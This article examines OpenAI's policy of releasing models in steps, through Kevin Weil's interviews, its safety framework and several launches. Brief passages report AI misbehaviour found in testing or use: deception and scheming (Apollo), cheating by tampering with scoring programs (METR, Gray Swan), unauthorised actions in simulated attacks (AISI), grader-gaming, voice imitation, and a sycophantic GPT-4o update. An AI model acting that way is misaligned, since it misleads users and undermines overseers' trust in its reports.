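# Kevin Weil on release speed, safety and iterative deployment at OpenAI

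## Kevin Weil's job at OpenAI and the company's policy of releasing in steps

Kevin Weil is an American technology executive who was chief product officer of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, from June 2024 to September 2025. In interviews during that time, he argued that a company should release AI models early and improve them by watching how people use them. OpenAI calls this practice iterative deployment and had adopted it before he arrived.

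Weil made his career in consumer software, as senior vice president of product at Twitter and vice president of product at Instagram, then co-founded the Libra cryptocurrency project at Facebook. He came to OpenAI from Planet Labs, a satellite-imaging company, where he was president for product and business. OpenAI (2024) announced his appointment on 10 June 2024 and put him in charge of a team that turned its research into products for consumers, developers and businesses.

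Weil left the product post on 2 September 2025 and announced on X that day that he was starting a group called OpenAI for Science (the post appears in Neowin's *OpenAI acquires Statsig, introduces new leadership changes*). His title became vice president. His former team, including Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, now reported to Fidji Simo, who had joined in mid-August as chief executive of applications, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI’s Chief Product Officer to Lead Science Discovery Group*. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Former Product Chief and Sora Head Leave Company* (2026) reports that Weil announced on 17 April 2026 that he was leaving OpenAI. The company split his group among its other research teams, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI loses three executives in one swoop*. In October 2026 he launched Warp Sciences with several co-founders. It plans an automated American laboratory for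 a stage of drug chemistry that pharmaceutical companies now send to China, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Ex-OpenAI science head Kevin Weil launches Warp Sciences with $215M*.

### Iterative deployment before and during Weil's time

Under iterative deployment, OpenAI releases a series of models and features, studies how people use each one, and changes the next one accordingly. A staged rollout applies to a single product, which the company gives to a small group before widening access.

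GPT-2, a text-generating model, was OpenAI's best-known early case of caution. In 2019 the company held back the full version because it feared malicious uses, and released the model in stages, starting with smaller versions.

By 2023 OpenAI had a general argument for releasing in steps, which it set out in *Planning for AGI and beyond*. The paper defines AGI, artificial general intelligence, as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". OpenAI argued that because most expert predictions about AI had been wrong, a developer that plans "in a vacuum" will probably plan badly. It does better to put weaker systems into use and learn from them in a tight feedback loop, which helps it avoid situations where it has only one chance to get things right. A gradual transition would also give people and governments time to see what the technology does, adjust the economy and write regulation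 while the stakes are still fairly low. OpenAI also believed that more use of AI would do good on the whole.

In its 2023 statement, OpenAI wrote that it was becoming more cautious about releases as its systems approached AGI, and that it would be more cautious than many users would like. It said that the harms of release might at some point outweigh the benefits, for instance if a release helped malicious actors or sped up an unsafe race between developers, and that it would then "significantly change our plans around continuous deployment". OpenAI gave no test for recognising that point, but it called for public standards on when a developer should stop a training run, release a model or withdraw one.

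OpenAI's fullest official account of its policy of releasing in steps, *How we think about safety and alignment*, dates from Weil's time as product chief. The company published it shortly before 7 March 2025, when Fortune (2025) reported on criticism of it by Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, who disputes its version of the GPT-2 story. In the document, OpenAI bases its case for early release on a contrast between two pictures of how AGI might arrive.

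OpenAI says it used to see the path to AGI as "discontinuous", with AI systems solving toy problems until, at some moment, one of them could change the world. On this view, developers can learn little about that moment from today's systems and can only rehearse for it by treating each new model with more caution than its abilities seem to call for. OpenAI gives its handling of GPT-2 as an example. It says it now sees the path as "continuous", with the first AGI as one point in a series of steadily more useful systems. On this view, each system resembles the next, so developers make the next one safe by learning from the present one, and release "aids rather than opposes safety". The change predates 2025, since the 2023 statement had already called the first AGI a point along a continuum.

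This argument depends entirely on each system resembling the next, and OpenAI itself has qualified the argument. In 2025 the company warned that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones trained in other ways. In 2023 it expected that even a transition that began slowly would probably move fast in its final stages. If that is right, there will be less time to learn between releases when mistakes would do the most harm.

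OpenAI claims three benefits for iterative deployment:

- **Learning about safety and misuse.** Real users find uses and faults that a laboratory misses, and the company can build what it learns into the next round of safeguards. This is the claim that the history of particular launches can best test.
- **Time for society to adapt.** People meet AI in increments and can adjust to each. How much time they get depends on the pace. The episode notes in Lenny's Newsletter's *OpenAI’s CPO on how AI changes must-have skills, moats, coding, startup playbooks* put the gap between model generations at three to four months, down from six to nine.
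- **Wider access.** More people get the use of the technology. That is a reason to release a model at all, and it bears on safety only indirectly.

According to the 2025 statement, if a model became too risky for ordinary release, OpenAI might confine it to a restricted environment or to trusted users, or release only tools that the model had helped to make. Early release to everyone is therefore the company's usual practice, but it allows for exceptions. The policy continued after Weil left the product job. In January 2026, Ziad Reslan of OpenAI's product policy staff was still explaining the reasons for it on an episode of the podcast *Scaling Laws* (Frazier and Reslan, 2026).

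### What OpenAI checks before a release

The method involves work before users get the model as well as learning from them afterward. Four terms for that earlier work recur in Weil's interviews and in his critics' arguments.

An *eval* is a test of how well, or how safely, a model does a particular thing. Product teams use evals to decide what they can build, because a task that a model gets right 99.95 percent of the time allows a different product from one it gets right 60 percent of the time (the figures are from the notes from Lenny's Newsletter). Safety teams use them to look for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone through the stages of making a biological weapon.

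*Red teaming* means having people try to make a system fail or cause harm before its release. OpenAI uses outside experts for this as well as its own staff.

A *system card* is a document in which a developer reports a model's safety tests, known risks and safeguards. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI promised to keep publishing its findings on severe risks with each release of a frontier model (one of its most capable models).

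The *Preparedness Framework* is OpenAI's written rules for testing models for severe risks and deciding what safeguards a release needs. The second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), is dated 15 April 2025 and defines "severe harm" as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It tracks biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement abilities that could cause such harm. A model that reaches the "High" level in one of these categories needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" needs them while it is still in development.

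The framework covers harms that iterative deployment cannot, because nobody can learn about them by letting them happen and fixing the next version. OpenAI tracks an ability only if, among other things, the harm would be new and either immediate or irreversible. In a footnote, OpenAI calls past deployments an important source of information about existing risks but accepts that new risks may call for safeguards against "harms that have never been realized". The two approaches overlap in one respect, since the framework lists gradually widening access, with monitoring for abuse, among its possible safeguards.

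Faster releases also changed how OpenAI tests its models. The company said it revised the framework in 2025 partly because it could now improve and release models more often. Every model the framework covers therefore goes through automated evals that can keep up with the schedule. Slower work, such as expert red teaming or laboratory studies, follows when the company's safety advisers ask for it.

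### Who decided on a launch

Weil ran OpenAI's products, and according to Lenny's Newsletter he oversaw the development of ChatGPT, the enterprise products and the API, which other firms use to build on OpenAI's models. A speaker's biography, Webex's *Discovery & AI*, adds the coding tool Codex. He did not run model research or safety work. When Sam Altman, the chief executive, reassigned duties in March 2025, he made Mark Chen responsible for progress in both "capability and safety" as chief research officer. He put Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, in charge of global deployment, meaning business strategy, partnerships and infrastructure. OpenAI's *Leadership updates* (2025) does not mention Weil.

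The Preparedness Framework sets out steps for reviewing models that might pose severe risks. Staff run the automated evals and write up the results in a Capabilities Report. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel drawn from several parts of the company, reads the report and judges whether the model has crossed a threshold. If it has, the group examines a second report, on the planned safeguards, then recommends release, more testing or stronger protection. The chief executive "or a person designated by them" makes the final decision and may also act without the group. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members and chair.

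The board of directors sits above the chief executive and may reverse a decision or order a different course. Its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and require reports from the company's leadership. OpenAI set up the committee in May 2024. That September, *An update on our safety & security practices* (OpenAI, 2024) announced that the committee would become an independent body under Zico Kolter. This arrangement predates the 2025 text of the framework. In a February 2025 update on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) already described both an advisory group that made recommendations to leadership and a board committee that oversaw major releases and could delay them.

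The chief product officer has no named role in any of this. Altman could have designated Weil to make a particular decision, since the rules allow him to choose anyone, but on paper Altman was responsible for approving or rejecting a powerful new model.

However, much of what a product team ships never goes through that procedure. The framework covers new frontier models, agents that clearly advance the state of the art, and changes large enough to make an earlier safety report out of date. It does not cover ordinary ChatGPT updates, unless the model's abilities jump unexpectedly, or risks below the bar for severe harm, which OpenAI handles through other policies. It also does not specify who makes the final decision on launches outside its scope, which are the ones closest to Weil's job.

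Weil can fairly be held responsible for which features of ChatGPT, the API and the business products reached users between June 2024 and the start of September 2025, and in what state. When he discussed whether a new model was safe enough to release, he spoke as a senior executive explaining a decision that was formally someone else's. Simo's organisation was responsible for launches after 2 September 2025. On that date she also gained a new head of product engineering for ChatGPT and Codex, as announced in OpenAI's *Vijaye Raji to become CTO of Applications with acquisition of Statsig* (2025).

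### Where Weil spoke about it

Weil's main public statements on release speed and safety all come from his time as chief product officer:

- 1 October 2024: DevDay, OpenAI's conference for software developers.
- 31 October 2024: a question session on Reddit, with written questions from users and written answers from OpenAI executives.
- 10 April 2025: Lenny's Podcast, an interview show about product management.
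- 16 May 2025: TBPN, a live talk show about the technology business.
- 21 August 2025: the podcast of the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis, recorded or released within days of Simo's arrival.

These sources differ in how closely they preserve his words. He typed his own answers on Reddit. The interview on Lenny's Podcast lasts an hour and a half, with about three minutes under the heading "Product reviews and iterative deployment", and Lenny's Newsletter paraphrased him in the summary it published with the interview. For several of his spoken appearances, the only written text is an automatic transcript. These transcripts drop words and get names wrong, so they are more reliable for his general argument than for his exact wording.

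## Weil's case for releasing early

Weil made his case in pieces, over several public appearances. Put together, his remarks amount to an argument with four premises, although the arrangement is not his:

1. Nobody, including the developer, knows everything a model can do before its release.
2. There are more capable people outside the company than inside it, so users will find things that staff and hired testers miss.
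3. Society and the models should adjust to each other as they go.
4. Safety limits how early a release can come, but otherwise earlier is better.

### Nobody knows all that a model can do

At DevDay on 1 October 2024, Weil said that OpenAI's product teams saw new abilities coming "through the mist". Staff might expect an ability without knowing whether the next model would get it right 90 or 99 percent of the time, according to the transcript in Latent Space's *Building AGI in Real Time* (2024). In April 2025 he told Lenny's Newsletter that it was better to ship a product "even when you don't know the full set of capabilities" and improve it in public. On 21 August 2025 he told Diamandis in *Open AI Insider on GPT-5, AGI & the Great AI Race* (2025) that OpenAI sometimes noticed what a model could do only after launching it.

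Weil's DevDay remark is about planning, since a team cannot design a product around a model that does not exist yet. His August remark is about a finished model the company has already tested, and it gives more support to early release. Even so, a company that does not know what its model can do cannot rule out harmful abilities, which could equally be a reason to test for longer. Weil's conclusion follows only if the company would learn more from a release than from extra months of testing.

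### More capable people are outside the company

Weil's reason for thinking so came from Ev Williams, a co-founder of Twitter, where Weil had worked. Williams had remarked that however many smart people a company has inside its walls, there are "way more" outside. Weil recalled this at DevDay after reading Altman a question from an audience member, who said many people in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems act as people intend) feared that OpenAI was now only claiming to take their concerns seriously. Altman replied that OpenAI cared a great deal about safe systems and called iterative deployment one of its most important safety positions. Weil added that OpenAI worked hard to foresee what could go wrong, using its own staff and the red teamers it could hire, but that "launching iteratively and launching carefully", and learning from what people did with the models, was also a big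 part of getting things right.

Weil defended release as a supplement to red teaming. Altman then applied the point to agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, and said that "pressure testing from the whole outside world" would become critical for them.

In April 2025 Weil also used the same remark to reassure start-up founders that OpenAI would never have enough people to build every product itself. In August he gave a version of it as a reason to watch rivals. The remark is plainly true of product ideas, but it works as a safety argument only if outsiders run into the fault and the company hears about it.

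Weil told Diamandis that OpenAI tests a model internally and externally before launch, but then "you give it to 700 million people", who test it in new ways. He said the company learns about faults from comments on Reddit, Twitter and LinkedIn, complaints from friends and through customer support, and usage data. His example was GPT-5, released that month. Users found its personality "a little bit wooden", and OpenAI quickly shipped a warmer version. That fault was easy to catch because anyone can tell that a chatbot is stiff and has every reason to complain. But a user who believes a false medical answer won't know to report it, and someone misusing the model will keep quiet, so OpenAI depends on its own monitoring to find those faults.

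### Society should adjust along with the models

On Lenny's Podcast, Weil said that OpenAI and its users were learning about the models together, including where they were "good and bad and weird". He said that by releasing early, the company could "co-evolve together with the rest of society". OpenAI made a similar argument in 2023, that a gradual transition gives people and governments time, but Weil put more weight on the company's own learning.

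Weil told Lenny's Newsletter that people were adjusting to AI much as he had adjusted to riding in a Waymo, a driverless taxi. In the first seconds he watched anxiously for cyclists. Five minutes later he had calmed down, and after another ten he was bored and answering email. But people can get used to something without understanding its risks, and schools, courts and regulators take far longer to adapt than a passenger does.

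A better example came up later in the interview, when the host, Lenny Rachitsky, asked about Libra, Weil's old project at Facebook. Weil called it probably the biggest disappointment of his career. The team had tried to launch a new blockchain, a currency based on a basket of others, and payments inside WhatsApp and Messenger all at once, when Facebook's reputation was very poor. He thought the team might have done better to "introduce the new things one at a time". He did not connect this with OpenAI's policy, but Libra's big launch alarmed people whom a series of small ones might have won over.

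### Safety as a limit on early release

Diamandis asked Weil how OpenAI decided how much of its technology to hold back, and whether it was releasing new abilities at a set rate. "Not really," Weil answered. He said OpenAI wanted to get AI to people as soon as it felt the technology was ready, rather than perfect it in private first. It "obviously" wanted to do this safely, which he called "its own sort of guard", but otherwise he preferred to release earlier and learn from what people did with it.

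In Weil's argument, safety is both one of the things a company learns about from release and a condition that a model must meet beforehand. His answer to Diamandis did not define that condition. The Preparedness Framework defines it for the most severe risks, but for everything else the company judged whether a model was "ready".

At DevDay, Altman said that OpenAI could have launched o1, its first reasoning model, sooner if it had not cared about safety, but that some things would have gone really wrong. He thought the damage would have been manageable with o1 but unacceptable by the time of a model like o3. The company therefore started conservatively with new technology and relaxed its restrictions over time.

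At the same event, Weil discussed the timing of o1's release in terms of features. OpenAI had to choose between releasing the model early, to learn from its use, and waiting until it could do everything that earlier models did. It chose to release o1 without function calling, which lets a model operate other software, or structured outputs, which put its answers in a fixed format. Weil promised both by the end of the year. The phrase "release early" covers both releasing a product that lacks features and releasing one whose dangers are unknown, but the first is much less risky.

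### An illustration: a one-in-a-million harm

The statistical core of Weil's argument is easiest to see with numbers. The following example is an illustration, and its failure rate is invented.

Suppose a model does something harmful at random in one of every million conversations. A company that runs 100,000 test conversations has a chance of 1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^100,000, or about 10 percent, of seeing the harm at least once. It would need about three million test conversations for a 95 percent chance. If it releases the model to 700 million users, the number Weil gave Diamandis, and each has one conversation, the harm will occur about 700 times. Releasing the model therefore reveals the fault, but users are harmed in the process.

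How bad that is depends on the harm. It is reasonable to accept 700 rude replies to find a bug, but not 700 people being encouraged to hurt themselves. The company also has to recognise these cases among 700 million conversations.

The same arithmetic favours a staged rollout over a launch to everyone. If the company first gave the model to 1 percent of its users, their seven million conversations would include about seven cases on average, and almost certainly at least one. The company would have nearly the same chance of finding the fault while causing a hundredth of the harm.

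The example understates how much testers find, because red teamers look for trouble and 100,000 of their conversations should turn up more problems than 100,000 ordinary ones. It also doesn't address whether a company can learn much about a stronger model from a fault found in a weaker one, which some of OpenAI's critics doubt.

### Competition and product reviews

Weil also had reasons for speed that had nothing to do with safety. When Rachitsky asked why so many people thought of ChatGPT and AI as almost the same thing, Weil said that "being first helps", and that this was one reason OpenAI concentrated on moving quickly. He said OpenAI had once been perhaps 12 months ahead of everyone else, but by April 2025 any lead it had was no longer massive. He compared this to the four-minute mile: once one runner had broken it, others soon followed. If rivals can copy an advance that easily, a company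 has only a short time to benefit from being first.

In August he told Diamandis that Google, Anthropic and others were building good models quickly, and that this was "motivation for us to also go faster". He thought competition was good for consumers and businesses. These reasons don't depend on OpenAI learning anything about safety from a release. They are also in tension with the company's 2023 statement, which gave an unsafe race between developers as a possible reason to change its release policy.

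Weil tried to keep senior executives from slowing down releases. Rachitsky asked whether he or Altman reviewed everything OpenAI released. Weil said the company held product reviews for key projects, but "I would never want us to be blocked on launching something" while a team waited for him or Altman. He thought it was a bad reason not to ship if he was travelling or Altman was busy. They followed the biggest launches closely but otherwise tried to leave teams alone. Weil was talking about executive approval and did not say that teams could skip safety tests. His answer does mean that, for smaller launches, the team that built a product usually decided whether it was ready.

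Weil accepted that this way of working produced mistakes. He said Altman pushed people to move fast and understood that some launches would fail: "We'll roll it back." OpenAI rolled back a GPT-4o update later the same month. A rollback stops further harm but cannot undo what has already happened to users, so Weil's tolerance for mistakes makes most sense when they do little harm, as with the example he gave, OpenAI's "horrible" names for its models.

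### "The worst AI model you will ever use"

Weil's best-known line on the subject is usually shortened to the claim that today's model is the worst you'll ever use. On Lenny's Podcast, he said he tried to remind himself that "the AI models that you're using today" are "the worst AI model you will ever use for the rest of your life".

Rachitsky had just asked whether Weil could hint at anything exciting to come. Weil answered that models were getting smarter, faster and cheaper, and that one of OpenAI's small models now cost about a hundredth of what an older one had cost a couple of years before. He added that they were "getting safer too" and that with each iteration they hallucinated less, meaning they less often presented something false as fact. The line about the worst model came a few sentences later. When Rachitsky applied it to people who thought OpenAI's video generator was not good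 enough yet, Weil replied "Model maximalism," the name of his product philosophy.

Model maximalism is advice about where product teams should spend effort. A team can surround a model with scaffolding, which is extra code, checks and rules that catch the model's mistakes or work around them. Weil told Lenny's Newsletter that OpenAI did not spend much time on this, because a better model would arrive in about two months and remove the current limitations. He said developers whose products barely worked should keep going. He had given the same advice at DevDay, where he recommended building for what a model "can just barely not do". In August 2025 he told developers not to build a business on patching a weakness that the next model would remove.

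Weil allowed exceptions for the kinds of errors "you just don't want to make", and OpenAI did build scaffolding for those. He did not list them, but the choice matters a great deal because a team will leave the other errors for a later model to fix. At DevDay he added that a company with more than 200 million weekly users could not tell its users to live with a bug for three months because something better was coming.

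People can read the line about the worst model as a forecast, advice or a claim about safety, and the evidence for each differs.

It has held up well as a forecast that AI models will become more capable. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests AI models, scored OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra six points above its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on its general index in September 2026. GPT-6.2 Astra gained another five points in November, according to the firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). But a new model can be worse at a particular job. GPT-6.2 Sol, a cheaper model released alongside GPT-6.2 Astra, scored three points below GPT-6.1 Sol on the firm's coding index, mainly because it more often left key facts out of its answers to questions about code.

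As advice to builders, the line holds as long as models generally keep improving. Rachitsky gave the example of Bolt, a tool for making software, whose makers had struggled for seven years until Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet suddenly made it work. But such stories come from companies that survived the wait. A start-up that runs out of money before the right model appears doesn't benefit from being right about the trend.

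The line needs the most evidence when read as a claim about safety. If each model is safer than the one before, a company can release early, find harms, and expect the next version to reduce them. Weil did not explicitly apply the line to safety, but he had just told Rachitsky that models were getting safer, giving hallucination as his example.

### Are the models getting safer?

The podcast came out on 10 April 2025, about two weeks after its recording, and OpenAI published contrary evidence on hallucination within a week. On 16 April the company released the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini with a system card (OpenAI, 2025) that compared them with o1 on two hallucination tests. PersonQA contains questions about publicly available facts about people, and SimpleQA contains about 4,000 short factual questions.

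| Model | PersonQA: hallucination rate | PersonQA: correct | SimpleQA: hallucination rate | SimpleQA: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 16% | 47% | 44% | 47% |
| o3 | 33% | 59% | 51% | 49% |
| o4-mini | 48% | 36% | 79% | 20% |

The PersonQA rate doubled from o1 to o3 and tripled from o1 to o4-mini. OpenAI expected o4-mini to do badly because smaller models know less about the world, so comparing o1 with o3 is a fairer test of Weil's claim. OpenAI found that o3 made more claims overall, and so got more right as well as more wrong. The figures fit that account if both PersonQA columns are shares of all the questions, since o1 would then have left more than a third of them unanswered and o3 fewer than a tenth. OpenAI wrote that it needed more research to understand the cause.

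Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, doubted that the PersonQA result deserved the dozens of headlines it received, because OpenAI had shared so little about the test. That is a good reason not to conclude that o3 was less truthful in general. But hallucination rose on both of OpenAI's own tests, contrary to Weil's claim that it fell with every iteration.

Other results in the system card were mixed. On a set of difficult harmful requests, o3 avoided unsafe answers 92 percent of the time, the same as o1. It did better than o1 on requests for self-harm instructions (100 percent to o1's 85) and worse on threatening hate speech (82 to o1's 91). Outside testers at Apollo Research found that o3 and o4-mini schemed less than o1 in tests of deception, though both still sometimes deceived users. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, caught o3 trying to cheat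 in about 1 percent of its task attempts.

By late 2026 the evidence on hallucination was better for Weil, but still uneven. Artificial Analysis's AA-Omniscience test, which has 6,000 questions on 42 topics, penalises a model for guessing instead of admitting that it does not know (Artificial Analysis, 2025). The firm's "hallucination rate" measures how often a model guesses when it does not know the right answer. At maximum effort the rate fell from 92 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51 percent for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. In November, Artificial Analysis put GPT-6.2 Astra at 59 percent. The rise is less certain than the fall because it is much smaller and the firm may have changed the test slightly between the two articles.

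OpenAI's own figures also showed that GPT-6 Astra hallucinated less than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. On launch day the company first gave hallucination rates of 4.2 percent for Astra and 12.2 percent for Sol, then changed them to 2 and 9.4 percent, as Fortune (2026) reported. The two organisations' rates differ so widely that neither number means much without a description of the test behind it.

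A separate problem is that agents sometimes cheat to complete ordinary tasks, for instance by tampering with the program that scores their work. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, measures how often they do this, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs, the lowest rate of any model tested.

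Gray Swan's 0.8 percent is the share of dishonest runs among all runs of practical tasks, while Artificial Analysis's 59 percent is the share of guesses among only the factual questions that the model failed to answer correctly. The two figures are not comparable, and a model can do well on one and badly on the other, as GPT-6.2 Astra did. Gray Swan compared Astra with other companies' models, so its figure alone does not show that OpenAI's models cheat less with each version.

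Some evidence from the same months points the other way. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that GPT-6 Astra, with its protective filters off, took unauthorised actions more often than two earlier OpenAI models in simulated security tests (*GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*, 2026). Judging from experience rather than measurement, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought that GPT-6.2 Astra was good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly, which was not always what the user wanted, and that it seemed "pretty misaligned" (*Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, 2026).

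OpenAI's models have therefore become safer in some respects, but not in every respect or with every release. This limits how far a company can apply model maximalism to safety. On OpenAI's own test, o3 made twice as many false statements about people as o1, so a developer who had relied on the next model to fix this problem would have found it worse.

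## Launches that were delayed, corrected or withdrawn

OpenAI postponed two prominent products during Weil's first months as product chief, and in April 2025 it withdrew an update to ChatGPT within days of releasing it. Weil commented on all three products, though not always on the reasons for the delays.

### Advanced voice mode

OpenAI presented GPT-4o in May 2024 with a voice mode that answered almost at once. Earlier systems used three separate programs to transcribe speech, write a reply and read it aloud. GPT-4o did all three itself and responded in 320 milliseconds on average, about as long as a person takes in conversation, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024). In a notice in its iPhone app, OpenAI promised paying subscribers a first version "in the coming weeks", as Willison noted in *ChatGPT in “4o” mode is not running the new features yet* (2024).

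In May 2024, OpenAI disabled a voice called Sky because it sounded too much like the actress Scarlett Johansson, who had refused to lend the company her voice. On 25 June, it announced a delay to the voice mode itself. It had planned to give the feature to a small group of subscribers that month but needed another month to "reach our bar to launch", according to the statement in 9to5Google's *ChatGPT’s upgraded Voice Mode is being delayed* (2024). The company was improving the model's ability to detect and refuse certain content, working on the user experience, and preparing its computers to serve millions of people without slowing down. It described the small group as part of its "iterative deployment strategy" and expected all Plus subscribers to have the feature in the autumn.

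Bloomberg's *OpenAI Delays Launch of Voice Assistant to Address Safety Issues* (2024) mentions only safety in its headline. OpenAI did not rank its reasons, but the need to serve millions of users cannot be the main reason for postponing a test with a small group. Content refusals and the user experience better explain that month's delay, while capacity helps explain why everyone else had to wait until autumn.

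OpenAI released the voice mode to the small group at the end of July and to its other Plus subscribers in September. Outside developers could build the same technology into their own apps from 1 October, as Albergotti reported in *New OpenAI update brings advanced voice features to any app* (2024).

OpenAI had announced Weil's appointment only 15 days before the delay, so he had little to do with the original schedule. The three reasons for the delay came from the company. Weil did not explain it at DevDay or, as far as published summaries show, in the Reddit session.

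OpenAI published the system card on 8 August, while the small test was running. More than 100 outside red teamers, who spoke 45 languages between them, had tried the model from early March to late June. In the last of four rounds, 65 of them used the voice mode in the iPhone app, as customers would. If OpenAI had kept to its first schedule, subscribers would have received the feature just as this testing ended. The system card lists the main dangers specific to voice and what the company did about them:

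| Risk | Safeguard | Result in OpenAI's tests |
|---|---|---|
| Speaking in a real person's voice | Only preset voices; a second program ends the conversation if it hears another | Caught every meaningful deviation |
| Identifying a stranger from a recording | Training to refuse | Correct refusals rose from 83% to 98% |
| Guessing traits such as intelligence from a voice | Training to refuse, or to hedge when asked about an accent | Correct responses rose from 60% to 84% |
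| Reproducing copyrighted music | Filters, and an instruction not to sing during the small test | No figure |
| Erotic or violent speech | Blocking requests whose transcript contains it | No figure |

The first risk had already occurred in testing, when GPT-4o on rare occasions started imitating the user's voice without being asked. OpenAI found this fault before any subscriber could, which is a point in favour of testing before release. Only about one in 20 to 25 of the conversations that the safeguard cut off was a false alarm.

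OpenAI released the voice mode with other problems unsolved. Background noise, echoes and interruptions sometimes weakened the model's safety training. Some early testers also talked to the model as if they had a bond with it, saying things such as "This is our last day together." OpenAI said these cases appeared benign, but it wanted to know how such attachments develop over longer periods and said a more diverse population of users would help define the risk. Early release is therefore part of how the company researches this kind of harm, with users as the subjects. At DevDay, Altman admitted that the voice mode had affected him too and that he could not help being polite to it. He said natural-sounding systems would trigger "parts of our neural circuitry" that evolved for dealing with other people.

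#### Why it could not sing

At DevDay, a developer asked why the voice mode could not sing. Weil said that Altman kept asking him the same thing. The model was capable of singing, he said, and "Happy Birthday" would have been fine, but OpenAI had no licence for copyrighted songs, and it was difficult to tell these from songs that were allowed. He explained that it was "easier in finite time to say no" and add the ability later, because there were penalties for getting such things wrong. Willison (2024) attributes this answer to Weil in *OpenAI DevDay 2024 live blog*.

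One of the two men then said it was fair that people were tired of waiting for the voice mode. He said OpenAI could have waited longer and perfected its filters for copyrighted music, but "we decided we would just ship it", according to the transcript in *Building AGI in Real Time (OpenAI Dev Day 2024)* (2024). The speaker was probably Weil. The automatic labels in Latent Space's version attribute the remark to Altman, but the speaker goes on to say that "Sam has asked me" four or five times about singing.

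The remark describes a cautious choice, though it sounds reckless out of context. OpenAI lacked a filter that could separate permitted songs from forbidden ones, so it banned all of them and released the rest of the product. This let it launch sooner without the legal risk, and users lost only a minor feature. By the Reddit session on 31 October, the company was working on loosening the ban, according to a forum summary, *Reddit AMA with Sam Altman, Kevin Weil, Srinivas Narayanan, and Mark Chen* (2024). The method works when a developer can identify the risky ability in advance and switch it off, but a developer can't switch off a user's attachment to a friendly voice in the same way.

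### Sora

OpenAI announced Sora, a model that generates video, in February 2024 but did not release it to the public until 9 December. In the Reddit session, a user asked whether computing demands or safety had caused the delay. Weil replied that OpenAI needed to "perfect the model", "get safety/impersonation/other things right" and increase its computing capacity, according to Shopifreaks' *Highlights from OpenAI's Ask Me Anything on Reddit* (2024).

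This is Weil's clearest statement about a particular delay, and OpenAI's records support the part about safety. Red teamers in nine countries were testing the product when he wrote it. The *Sora System Card* (2024) says they worked from September into December and examined more than 15,000 generated videos. They found that users could get sexual material past the safeguards by giving it a medical or science-fiction setting, and might turn a harmless upload into a deepfake, a realistic fake video of a real person. OpenAI added protections against both before the launch. But Weil didn't say which of his three reasons was holding up the release, or whether Sora would have come out sooner if the safety work had finished early.

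Over nine months, more than 300 artists and other early users made over 500,000 requests to Sora. Artists complained that a visible watermark got in the way of their work, so OpenAI let paying customers download videos without one, leaving only hidden data that identified the files as AI-made. Weil treats feedback from users as a way to find faults, but users also ask for fewer restrictions, and the people whom a fake video might deceive are not consulted.

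The December release strictly limited how users could show real people. Most users could not upload pictures or videos of a person. OpenAI let a small group do so and monitored them closely, "in keeping with our practice of iterative deployment". Even that group could not upload pictures or videos of children. OpenAI also allowed only adult users and rewrote prompts to remove the names of public figures.

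In OpenAI's tests, the child-detection filter missed 34 of 1,589 realistic images of children, and about five of roughly 200 prohibited requests for nudity got through every check. These rates are low for a test, but a popular video service receives millions of requests, some from people who will keep trying until one works. This is a good reason to withhold a feature from most users in addition to filtering its use.

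#### The Sora 2 app and its closure

OpenAI launched Sora 2 on 30 September 2025, together with a social app in which every video was AI-generated. Weil had left the product job four weeks earlier, so Simo, Altman and the Sora team were responsible for the decisions people argued about.

The app allowed more use of real faces than the 2024 release, but it required consent. People could put themselves into videos through a feature called Cameo and decide who else could use their likeness. Users could not depict someone simply by uploading a photograph, according to TBPN Digest's *Sam Altman and Bill Peebles on Sora's launch* (2025). Altman let everyone use his likeness. He said that contacts in Hollywood first called this reckless, but that several had changed their minds by the third day. He predicted that within months celebrities would worry more about appearing too rarely than about appearing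 at all.

Requiring consent could not protect people who had died. In October, OpenAI stopped users from making videos of Martin Luther King Jr. after his estate objected to disrespectful ones. The company had also required copyright holders to opt out if they did not want their characters in the app. Familiar characters filled the feed within days, and Altman soon promised the owners more control. The title of one news report, *OpenAI wasn’t expecting Sora’s copyright drama*, suggests that the company had not foreseen the reaction. This is surprising, since OpenAI had stopped its voice mode from singing a year earlier because of copyright.

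In the same report, an OpenAI executive drew a different lesson from the launch, that the company would need more computing power. Sora was then at the top of Apple's list of free apps. OpenAI closed it in April 2026, and the press reported commercial reasons, including the cost of running it. In his blog post *Sora 2*, Altman had written that OpenAI would discontinue the service if most users did not feel, looking back over six months, that it had made their lives better, and the company could not fix the problem. The reported reasons were unrelated to this condition, so the closure is not evidence that OpenAI withdraws products that turn out to be harmful.

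### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT sycophantic. It praised poor ideas and encouraged people in their anger, doubts and impulsive plans. By 27 April the company could see something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. The next day it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI published a short explanation on 29 April and a longer one on 2 May.

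This was a routine improvement to a product with about 500 million weekly users, so the Preparedness Framework did not cover it and it was close to Weil's own job.

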